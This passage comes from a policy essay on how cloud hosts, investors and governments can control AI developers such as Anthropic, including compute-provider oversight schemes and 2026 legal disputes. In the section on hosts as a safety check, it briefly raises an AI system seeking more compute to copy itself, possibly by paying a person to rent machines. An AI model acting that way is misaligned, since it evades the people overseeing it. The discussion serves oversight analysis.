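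Customer demand gives Anthropic stronger protection. Many businesses choose a cloud partly for the models it offers, and a company that has tested its software with Claude may not accept a substitute. This protection depends on Claude remaining better than the alternatives for enough customers.

### What would a cloud company keep if it sold its shares?

If Amazon sold its whole stake in Anthropic, it would lose its share of any future gains and perhaps some rights to information. It would still own the machines, Anthropic would still owe it the minimum payments, and nothing would change for Bedrock's customers. If Anthropic instead moved all its own work to other clouds once the contract allowed, Amazon would lose the power to delay or withhold Anthropic's computing capacity, but it would remain a shareholder and could still sell Claude on Bedrock for as long as their agreement lasted.

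| Power | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Delay, reduce or withhold capacity | Owning the machines, within the limits of the hosting contract |
| Observe power use and traffic, or gain physical access | Owning or operating the machines |
| Share in the developer's gains, and vote if the shares allow it | Owning shares |
| Receive accounts, advance notice or a seat as a board observer | An agreement made with the investment |
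| Use the developer's models in its own products | A licence |
| Get new models first, or at the same time as the developer's own customers | A partnership or distribution agreement |
| See customers and prices, suspend accounts and recommend rival models | The customer relationship |

These sources of control are easier to separate in law than in negotiations. Microsoft obtained its licence and exclusive rights when OpenAI needed both money and a supercomputer, and few other companies could have provided both. Owning scarce machines can therefore help a company negotiate for rights that ownership alone would not give it.

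SpaceX, by comparison, rents machines to Anthropic but isn't publicly known to own shares in it, hold a licence to Claude or resell it. SpaceX can give notice and take back its machines when the contract allows, which would hurt Anthropic more than any single decision about which models Bedrock offers. But it has no known right to see Anthropic's accounts or get early access to its models, and Anthropic's customers don't have to deal with it.

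## Can governments control a developer through the company that hosts its models?

A government can stop a developer's models from running by ordering the host to cut the developer off, which hosts can already do. It is much harder for a government to use the host to judge whether a model is safe, because the host usually can't tell which model is running.

The US government tried to restrict Anthropic twice in 2026. In February, the Pentagon tried to forbid its contractors, including Anthropic's main hosts, from doing any business with the company, but a court blocked the ban. In June, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic directly, and Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models within about a day.

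### Customer checks and the four roles

Banks have to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. US export controls at the time stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them through the cloud, and American providers did not have to check who their customers were.

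The proposed duties apply only to customers whose total computing passes a threshold. Providers can calculate that total easily because they bill by the chip-hour. They would verify these customers' identities, keep records, report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, and refuse service to those the government named. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American clouds, arguing that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a country can't take back a chip it has exported. Their scheme covers training but not inference, though they thought governments might later want to oversee deployment too.

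In 2024, Heim and colleagues expanded this idea into four roles for compute providers. They compared these with the duties of airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

| Role | Example | Could providers do it in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guard the site and network so that thieves can't take a model's weights | Yes against opportunistic criminals, no against state-backed hackers |
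| Record keeper | Keep logs that let investigators trace a harmful AI system to its developer | Yes, and billing already requires much of it |
| Verifier | Check a developer's claim that it trained several small models and not one large one | Probably, for the type and amount of computing |
| Enforcer | Refuse machines to an unlicensed developer, or shut down a model that spreads like a computer worm | Yes for a whole account, no for a single model unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data |

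The provider would supplement the regulation of developers. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before training a model above a certain size. A developer tells its provider that it is training five smaller models, none of which requires notice. The provider checks this claim against the computing power used and the traffic between chips. If the pattern looks like one large model, the provider alerts the regulator, without having to decide whether the model is dangerous, and the regulator investigates.

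### What can a host infer without reading the workload?

A host can probably tell from usage records whether a customer is training or running models, and on what scale, unless the customer fakes the evidence. A customer can easily fake names and addresses, but would find it very hard to fake billing records, which show what machines it had and for how long. It can also disguise its power use and network traffic, but Heim and colleagues expect this to slow the customer's work down.

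A customer could also split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer with enough chips for a very large run would then stand out even if it used each provider only briefly.

Software can help sort customers' computing jobs. In one experiment, a program trained on records of chip activity classified AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. A 5% error rate may still be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

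Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that the law requires it to report, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It finds nine or ten of the reportable runs but also flags about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms are false. False alarms should be less of a problem for the very largest runs, because few customers rent tens of thousands of chips at once and the provider can ask each of them what it is doing.

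Large-scale inference is harder to judge. A training run has a beginning, an end and a measurable size, so a law can set a threshold for it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10²⁶ operations. The amount of computing in a deployment reflects how many copies of the model are running and how fast, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do or what people use it for. Ten thousand GPUs running a model for students doing homework could look much the same from outside as ten thousand running one for criminals writing malware.

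A dangerous deployment can also be small. A model with a trillion parameters can fit on one eight-chip server, and no provider would single out a customer for renting one server. Heim and colleagues suggest also considering other factors in deployment rules, such as whether a model can act on the outside world and how closely people supervise it. The developer knows these things, but the host generally doesn't.

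Confidential computing might eventually narrow this gap. A host could in principle use attestation to refuse any model whose fingerprint wasn't on an approved list. The physical attacks that weaken this technology are less worrying here than when a developer is keeping secrets from the host, because the tenant normally can't open the host's servers. But a matching fingerprint wouldn't show whether people were using the model safely.

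### What the law requires of hosts

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the people who ultimately owned or controlled it. A government advisory committee had criticised such broad checks as ineffective against cyberattacks, bad for privacy and harmful to American cloud companies abroad.

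President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The proposal could still go ahead, because an order from Trump's first term had also called for checks on foreign cloud customers. But no final rule appears to have followed, so American providers still seem to have no general duty to verify who rents their AI chips.

The rule would have done little about Anthropic or OpenAI because it concerned foreign customers. It let the government make providers restrict access for an account or a whole country, but only in response to malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues point out that it gave no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse.

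A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned helping anyone in China use controlled chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives has since passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of such chips. Both bills concern foreign access, not the safety of American models.

California came closer to making hosts responsible for domestic developers. A state bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers used to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

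The EU's AI Act mainly regulates companies that develop, supply or use AI, and a company doesn't fall into these groups just by renting out machines. A cloud company that sells access to a model may have duties of its own. The Act also affects hosts indirectly, because developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks, and a developer that rents its machines needs the host's help to do this. Other EU laws require cloud companies to maintain good security and large data centres to report their energy use. None of these duties amounts to the customer-identification scheme that Egan and Heim proposed.

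### The Pentagon's ban on doing business with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade them to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

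The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth wrote on X that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

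Taken literally, Hegseth's ban threatened Claude's existence as a commercial product. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so the ban would have stopped them from renting machines to Anthropic and offering Claude to their customers. Most of Claude's computing at the time probably ran on Amazon and Google chips. Yet Hegseth also expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and it did so through other companies' platforms.

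The formal designation in early March was much narrower, excluding Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. A further memorandum gave the department 180 days to remove Claude from all its systems and extended the prohibition to contractors' work for the department. A cloud company could comply by keeping Claude out of the services it provides to the military while still hosting it for everyone else.

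Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the wider ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the Pentagon could enforce the ban without announcement by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the threat, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

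By contrast, none of the three big cloud companies that host Anthropic's models is known to have stopped renting it machines or selling Claude to civilian customers. Google's current contract with Anthropic began in April and Amazon's in May. SpaceX, another military contractor, agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic six weeks after Judge Lin suspended the ban. These deals are good evidence that the hosts didn't expect the wider ban to last, but they don't show what the hosts would have done if the court had let it stand.

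The Pentagon justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. It also can't see the department's prompts, so its ban on certain military uses depends on the department keeping to the contract. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before it goes into use. In this deployment, at least, the developer had less practical control than the companies and officials operating the model.

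### Why one court ruled for Anthropic and another against it

Reports on the litigation seem to contradict each other because Anthropic brought two cases. The Pentagon had designated the company under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
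| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and a designation under a military procurement law | A designation under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains |
| Early decision | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |

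Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. The relevant law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. She wrote that openly insisting on contract terms has little to do with that risk. She also noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation, a senior Pentagon official told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

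The D.C. majority gave much more weight to the military's judgement. It found "ample support" for the conclusion that using Claude in the department's systems was a security risk, whether the department or its contractors used it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had defended a similar view after the California ruling, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military can't plan properly if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

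Thayer has a point about planning, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. But neither point explains why a cloud company should have to stop hosting Claude for hospitals and banks.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably accept the request, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

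The D.C. designation stands for now. Contractors may not use Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported after the April decision, but the designation does not stop them from hosting it for other customers. Anthropic warns investors that, however the cases end, customers could delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

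### The June export controls

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

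The directive didn't ban Americans from using the models, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable them for every customer to be sure of complying. The company presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they now needed such checks.

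The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the method was used to find a few minor, known software flaws. It said other public models could find them without any bypass.

The US government let some American companies use Mythos again on 26 June (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the restrictions on both Mythos and Fable four days later, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

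The restrictions limited who could use the models and didn't address whose machines they ran on. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention any hosting company, and no separate order to a host is publicly known. Hosts probably still had to help. On Bedrock, for example, Amazon itself would have had to block access. A government that wanted to stop a model against its developer's wishes would need to order every cloud company with a copy to block access.

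### Should hosts act as a safety check?

Developers have reasons to hide problems with their models, and regulators often have to rely on what developers report. A host keeps its own records, serves several developers and can act within minutes. Regulators would also have far fewer hosts to supervise than banking regulators have banks.

Hosts would be most useful when the developer can't or won't stop a model. If thieves copied Claude's weights and ran them on rented machines, Anthropic could not switch that copy off, but the host could. Egan and Heim also raise the possibility of an AI system trying to obtain more computing power, for example to copy itself. A host that checks every large customer's legal identity would make this harder, although the system might persuade or pay a person to rent the machines.

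A host may have financial reasons not to intervene. SpaceX relies heavily on Anthropic's rent, and Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close ties to a developer has unusually strong reasons to join it in false reporting. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licensing of providers.

A host that competes with the developer may be too eager to intervene. It could describe a commercial attack as a safety measure, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Musk's remark about reclaiming SpaceX's machines if Claude harmed humanity shows how vague a host's safety standard can be. A host should therefore not decide whether a rival's model is dangerous.

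Checking a deployment properly could also mean reading people's conversations. Billing records reveal little about individuals, but they can't show whether a model is helping someone make a weapon. If hosts began inspecting prompts for safety reasons, governments could demand the same access for other purposes. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when told to. Foreign customers might reasonably avoid a cloud provider that had to inspect their work for its government.

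The Pentagon dispute shows that governments can put pressure on hosts for political purposes as well as for safety. Hegseth's ban would have punished Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safety restrictions. Hosts also have less reason than the developer to resist. Anthropic provides only a small share of the big cloud companies' revenue, so one of them might decide that keeping it as a customer wasn't worth a fight with the government.

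The developer can still go to court. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not pressure the companies they regulate into cutting off a group to punish its views. Judge Lin cited that case in her ruling for Anthropic. But a developer whose hosts gave in immediately could lose most of its customers before it won its case.

A narrower role for hosts avoids some of these problems. Hosts could verify large customers' identities, keep usage records and carry out shutdown orders. A regulator would decide when to issue an order, under a law that required it to publish its reasons and allowed a quick appeal. Anthropic supports part of this idea. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and complained that the Commerce Department's order didn't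 meet that standard. The regulator would still need technical evidence about the model, and most of it would have to come from testing the model.

Even a well-designed system would cover only some developers. Google, Meta and SpaceX run their models mostly on their own machines, so they have no outside host to check on them. Heim and colleagues want the rules to apply to a company's internal computing too, but the company would be reporting on itself, and a regulator would need its own inspectors. Companies that own their data centres may still buy electricity from a power company, which could stop a model in an emergency. But the power company would know even less than a cloud company about what was running, and it would have to shut down everything else at the site.

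## How can a developer depend less on its compute providers?

A developer can spread its work over several providers and several types of chip, keep spare machines, sign longer contracts, lease chips for its own dedicated buildings, or own everything. Anthropic does most of these. Each makes losing a particular host less harmful, but costs money and usually leaves the developer dependent on someone else, such as a chip designer, landlord or lender.

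### Losing one of several providers

A developer with a second provider can send requests there if the first one fails or demands too much. But the developer then has to run and protect its software at every site, and placing a smaller order with each provider may earn it smaller discounts.

The protection depends on how the developer divides its capacity. Suppose a hypothetical developer gets 40% of its machines from one provider and 30%, 20% and 10% from three others, and all of them are busy. If it loses the largest provider, 60% of its capacity remains. To restore normal service, the other three would have to supply 100 machines for every 60 they supplied before, or two-thirds more. In general, if *s* is the share the developer loses, the remaining providers must increase their supply by *s* / (1 − *s*):

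| Provider lost | Capacity left | Extra capacity needed from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 67% |
| 30% | 70% | 43% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% |

The number of contracts is a poor measure of this risk. Suppose a developer has ten contracts, one for 55% of its capacity and nine for 5% each. If it lost the largest, it would need 122% more capacity from the other nine to replace it. A developer with four equal contracts would need 33% more from the other three if it lost one.

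Anthropic has many suppliers of very different sizes. In August 2026 it agreed to a $10 billion deal with Volta Infra, a company seven months old. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Anthropic's buying as a hedging strategy. Small deals protect only against small losses of capacity, however. Cape Fear Advisors put Akamai's contract at about $1.66 billion a year, so Anthropic would need about 22 contracts of that size to match what it will pay SpaceX at the full rate. If SpaceX provided between a quarter and a half of Anthropic's capacity in the third quarter, the other suppliers would have had to increase their combined capacity for Anthropic by between a third and 100% to replace it.

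Anthropic would also have little time to find that capacity. It buys computing 12 to 18 months before the machines become available, according to Global Data Center Hub, but from early 2027 SpaceX can end their deal on 90 days' notice. Most of the replacement would have to come from machines already running or about to start.

Separate providers can also share a weakness. Suppose the hypothetical developer's largest provider uses its own chips and the other three use Nvidia's. A serious flaw in Nvidia's software would then affect 60% of the developer's capacity, which is worse than losing any one provider.

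### Several types of chip

A developer that can use only Nvidia GPUs gains nothing from a provider whose only spare chips are TPUs. Anthropic can use Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. The software that assigns work among them took "years of significant investment to build", according to Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Forlini. Much of the cost comes from tuning the model for each type of chip and finding faults that appear on only one type.

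Supporting more chips doesn't always make it easier to leave a host. Many companies rent out Nvidia GPUs, so software tuned for them remains useful after a move. Amazon's Trainium chips are available mainly from Amazon, so the time Anthropic spends on them helps it little elsewhere. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Anthropic had committed to running its models on Trainium for the next decade, and Anthropic still calls Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads".

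TPUs used to tie their users to Google's data centres in a similar way. Anthropic now leases some TPUs to run in other companies' buildings, so it can use Google's design without Google hosting it. It still relies on Google's compiler and on the next generation of TPUs being good.

All four types also need high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor. Only three companies make it, so Anthropic can choose among chip designers more easily than among the factories that supply them.

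### Spare machines

A developer could prepare for the loss of a provider by renting more machines than it needs. If one provider supplies 40% of its machines, the other 60% must be enough to run its normal service for it to survive losing that provider without interruption. If the machines it needs cost $30 billion a year, it must pay $50 billion. Dividing the capacity evenly among four providers would lower the bill to $40 billion, if prices stay the same, because losing one would leave 75% of the machines.

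Few developers would leave that many accelerators idle, and Anthropic hasn't been able to. According to its filing, it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can serve.

Machines used for research can serve as a cheaper reserve. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its machines for customers and 40% for training and experiments. If its largest provider supplies no more than 40% of the machines, the developer can lose that provider and still serve every customer by stopping research. This works only if the remaining machines can run the models customers use, which is another reason to support several kinds of chips. It is also a temporary solution, because a developer that stops training for six months may end up with an outdated model. The developer could instead stop serving free users first and keep serving its business customers.

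### Longer contracts

A firm contract until 2033 prevents the provider from leaving next year for a customer who offers more. It has to bind the provider as well as the developer, since a provider that could leave on 30 days' notice would still be free to take the better offer.

In return, the developer gives up its own freedom to leave. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven Anthropic contracts worth $630 billion, about 70% of which can't be cancelled. Sean points out that Anthropic pays the big cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, so if a data centre opens a year late, Anthropic keeps the money in the meantime but doesn't have the machines.

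A simple example shows what the freedom to cancel is worth. A developer earns $60 billion in a strong year and needs $30 billion of computing. In a weak year it earns $40 billion and needs $20 billion of computing. Its other costs are $20 billion either way. It can commit to all $30 billion of computing, or it can commit to $20 billion and rent the rest on terms it can cancel, at a price 50% higher:

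| Profit, billions of dollars | Strong year | Weak year |
|---|---|---|
| All computing committed | 10 | −10 |
| One third cancellable | 5 | 0 |

The flexible arrangement gives a higher average profit only if the chance of a weak year is above one in three. A company that couldn't survive a loss of $10 billion might prefer it even if a weak year were much less likely.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same choice in December 2025. A company loses customers to competitors if it has too little capacity, but it may be unable to pay for all of it if it has too much. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

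Planning this cautiously reduces the risk of bankruptcy but makes shortages more likely. When demand grew much faster than planned in 2026, Anthropic had to buy short-term capacity at a far higher price. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's computing bill rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. Its caution about long contracts therefore probably helped make it dependent on SpaceX, whose contract is the easiest to end.

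### Capacity that may not arrive

Of Anthropic's $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments, only $4.3 billion falls due by the end of September 2027. Anthropic could lose SpaceX's capacity before then, since the two SpaceX agreements can end as early as April and May. Anthropic generally pays for capacity as it arrives, so the payment dates suggest that most of the machines under the conditional commitments won't be ready in time to replace SpaceX's.

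More secure capacity will arrive sooner. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to pay its committed long-term suppliers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. If SpaceX charges two to three times as much as these suppliers, replacing its machines at long-term prices might cost $12 billion to $19 billion a year. The new machines could therefore replace SpaceX's on paper, but Anthropic is also counting on them for growth.

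The conditional suppliers could well fail together, because many of them need to borrow from the same nervous lenders. Anthropic warns that capacity which depends on outside financing may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". In October, Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that have no substantial revenue besides what they earn from AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with these companies for tenants. But if he is right, Anthropic will have fewer alternatives just as SpaceX becomes free to leave, and SpaceX could ask for higher rent.

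Some of these contracts may be useful to Anthropic because they aren't firm. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic can end the ones it has the right to terminate. But the suppliers are most likely to fail when money is scarce, which could happen while Anthropic still needs the machines.

### Leased chips in dedicated buildings

Anthropic Direct, the company's programme for dedicated sites, lets it choose the chips after it has committed to the building. Chips and related equipment account for about 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully. On a $50 billion site, Anthropic could therefore commit $10 billion first and decide on the other $40 billion once it knew more about demand and which chips were best.

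The first of these sites opened in 2026. Global Data Center Hub says a company in the Fluidstack group provides development and operations. Tully writes that Anthropic will buy the chips in some cases, but the $125.2 billion arrangement in the filing is a lease. Anthropic's small spending on equipment so far also suggests that it mostly rents.

When accelerators are in short supply, Google or Amazon may want to keep them for its own models. An equipment lessor or property investor has no competing chatbot, and normally can't take back the equipment or building while Anthropic keeps to the lease. Leasing still doesn't give Anthropic physical control, because a partner's staff run the building and could reach the servers.

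The 20-year power agreements commit Anthropic for much longer than the chips do. Some sites will have their own gas-fired generators, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, whatever its price. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data centre company's power contract. If Anthropic stopped paying, lenders could lease the chips to someone else, but a power plant built for one site is much harder to reuse.

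Anthropic will also not own the data centres of Theseus Infrastructure, the August venture with Macquarie and GIC. According to Macquarie, the two investors will provide most of the equity for each project. Dina (2026) writes in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that Anthropic will not fund the sites either. It will pay rent under long-term agreements, and it has promised to cover any increase in local consumers' electricity prices that the sites cause.

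Macquarie and GIC invest in infrastructure for steady income over many years, so they have good reason to keep a tenant that pays and would have much less patience with one that didn't. Anthropic has replaced a supplier that might want its machines back, but the new one will expect rent for decades.

### Stargate and Google

Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large data centres, announced in January 2025 with Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi. The partners planned to spend $500 billion over four years. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle, although people often describe the Stargate sites as OpenAI's own. The data centre company Crusoe built the site with investors' money, and Oracle leases the buildings and supplies the Nvidia chips.

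| | Building | Chips | Day-to-day operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Direct | Partners | Leased by Anthropic, largely from Broadcom | Partners |
| Theseus | Macquarie's funds and GIC | Not announced | Theseus |
| Stargate, Abilene | Crusoe and investors | Oracle | Oracle and Crusoe |
| Google's own sites | Mostly Google | Google | Google |

At Abilene, OpenAI has less direct control than Anthropic has under its leases, because Oracle holds both the building lease and the chips. Oracle also borrows the money, which spares OpenAI a great deal of debt. Compared with an ordinary cloud contract, the arrangement gives OpenAI a site planned around its needs, from a supplier that doesn't make a leading model.

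OpenAI has since taken some steps towards ownership. In October 2025 it announced it would design its own accelerators with Broadcom. In January 2026 it invested $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank company that is to build and run a Stargate site in Milam County, Texas. The minority stake gives OpenAI an interest in SB Energy's success and perhaps some influence, but not ownership of the site.

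Google has gone much further. It has used its own TPUs since 2015, writes their software, owns most of its data centres and runs them with its own staff. No cloud company can cut off Gemini's computing or raise the price of all of it. Google's parent, Alphabet, paid for this with capital spending of about $91 billion in 2025. Anthropic's capital spending was $482 million in the first half of 2026.

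If demand for Gemini falls, Google can also move its accelerators to Search or YouTube, or rent them to customers such as Anthropic. A developer that sells only AI models would have fewer uses for idle accelerators, and the customers renting them might be its competitors. Full ownership is therefore riskier for Anthropic or OpenAI than for Google, even at the same price.

Owning data centres makes a developer less dependent on cloud providers, but the developer may not have built enough of them. Even Google relies on TSMC to make its chips and on utilities to power them, and it rents GPUs from SpaceX.

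A rough calculation shows why Anthropic can't simply copy Google. The research group Epoch AI reports that lenders committed $34.5 billion to finance a little over one gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic. If the chips cost about that much and make up 80% of the total, a complete one-gigawatt site costs about $43 billion. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its public share sale, the largest ever, would pay for fewer than two such sites, even if the company spent all of it on them.

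### Dependence on lenders and customers

Leasing moves the borrowing to other companies, but their lenders still have to trust Anthropic to pay its rent. In the TPU deal, $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion has no support from Broadcom. Epoch AI considers this part significant because its lenders accepted the risk that Anthropic might not pay.

If that confidence fades, Anthropic's next data centre will cost more or won't be built. The machines it already leases should be safe for as long as it pays, but a fast-growing developer always needs more. Lenders can also leave a supplier such as Nscale with no site to offer simply by declining to lend, without threatening anyone.

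Credit from suppliers can postpone this problem. Anthropic can pay its chip rent with Broadcom notes that charge 9% interest. Rijo explains that this interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. At that rate, $10 billion of rent becomes about $15.4 billion of debt after five years. The delay helps if Anthropic's revenue grows quickly, but otherwise the added debt makes the problem worse.

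Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, notes that it would probably use up its cash quickly without raising more, given its spending plans, and that borrowing has become more expensive. About $70 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. A year at that level would bring in $68 billion, which wouldn't quite cover those commitments, let alone salaries, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing.

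As Kahn stresses, Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while some of the company's own commitments run until 2045. Anthropic is now less at risk of a provider taking machines away and more at risk of losing customers to a competitor's better model. Pressure to keep revenue growing could also affect how Anthropic deploys its models. For example, delaying a release for further safety tests costs more when the rent on the machines is due regardless.

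The cloud companies still have some influence over that revenue because much of it comes through their marketplaces. Anthropic leased the buildings partly to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it could struggle to pay the rent if those companies persuaded many of their marketplace customers to use other models.
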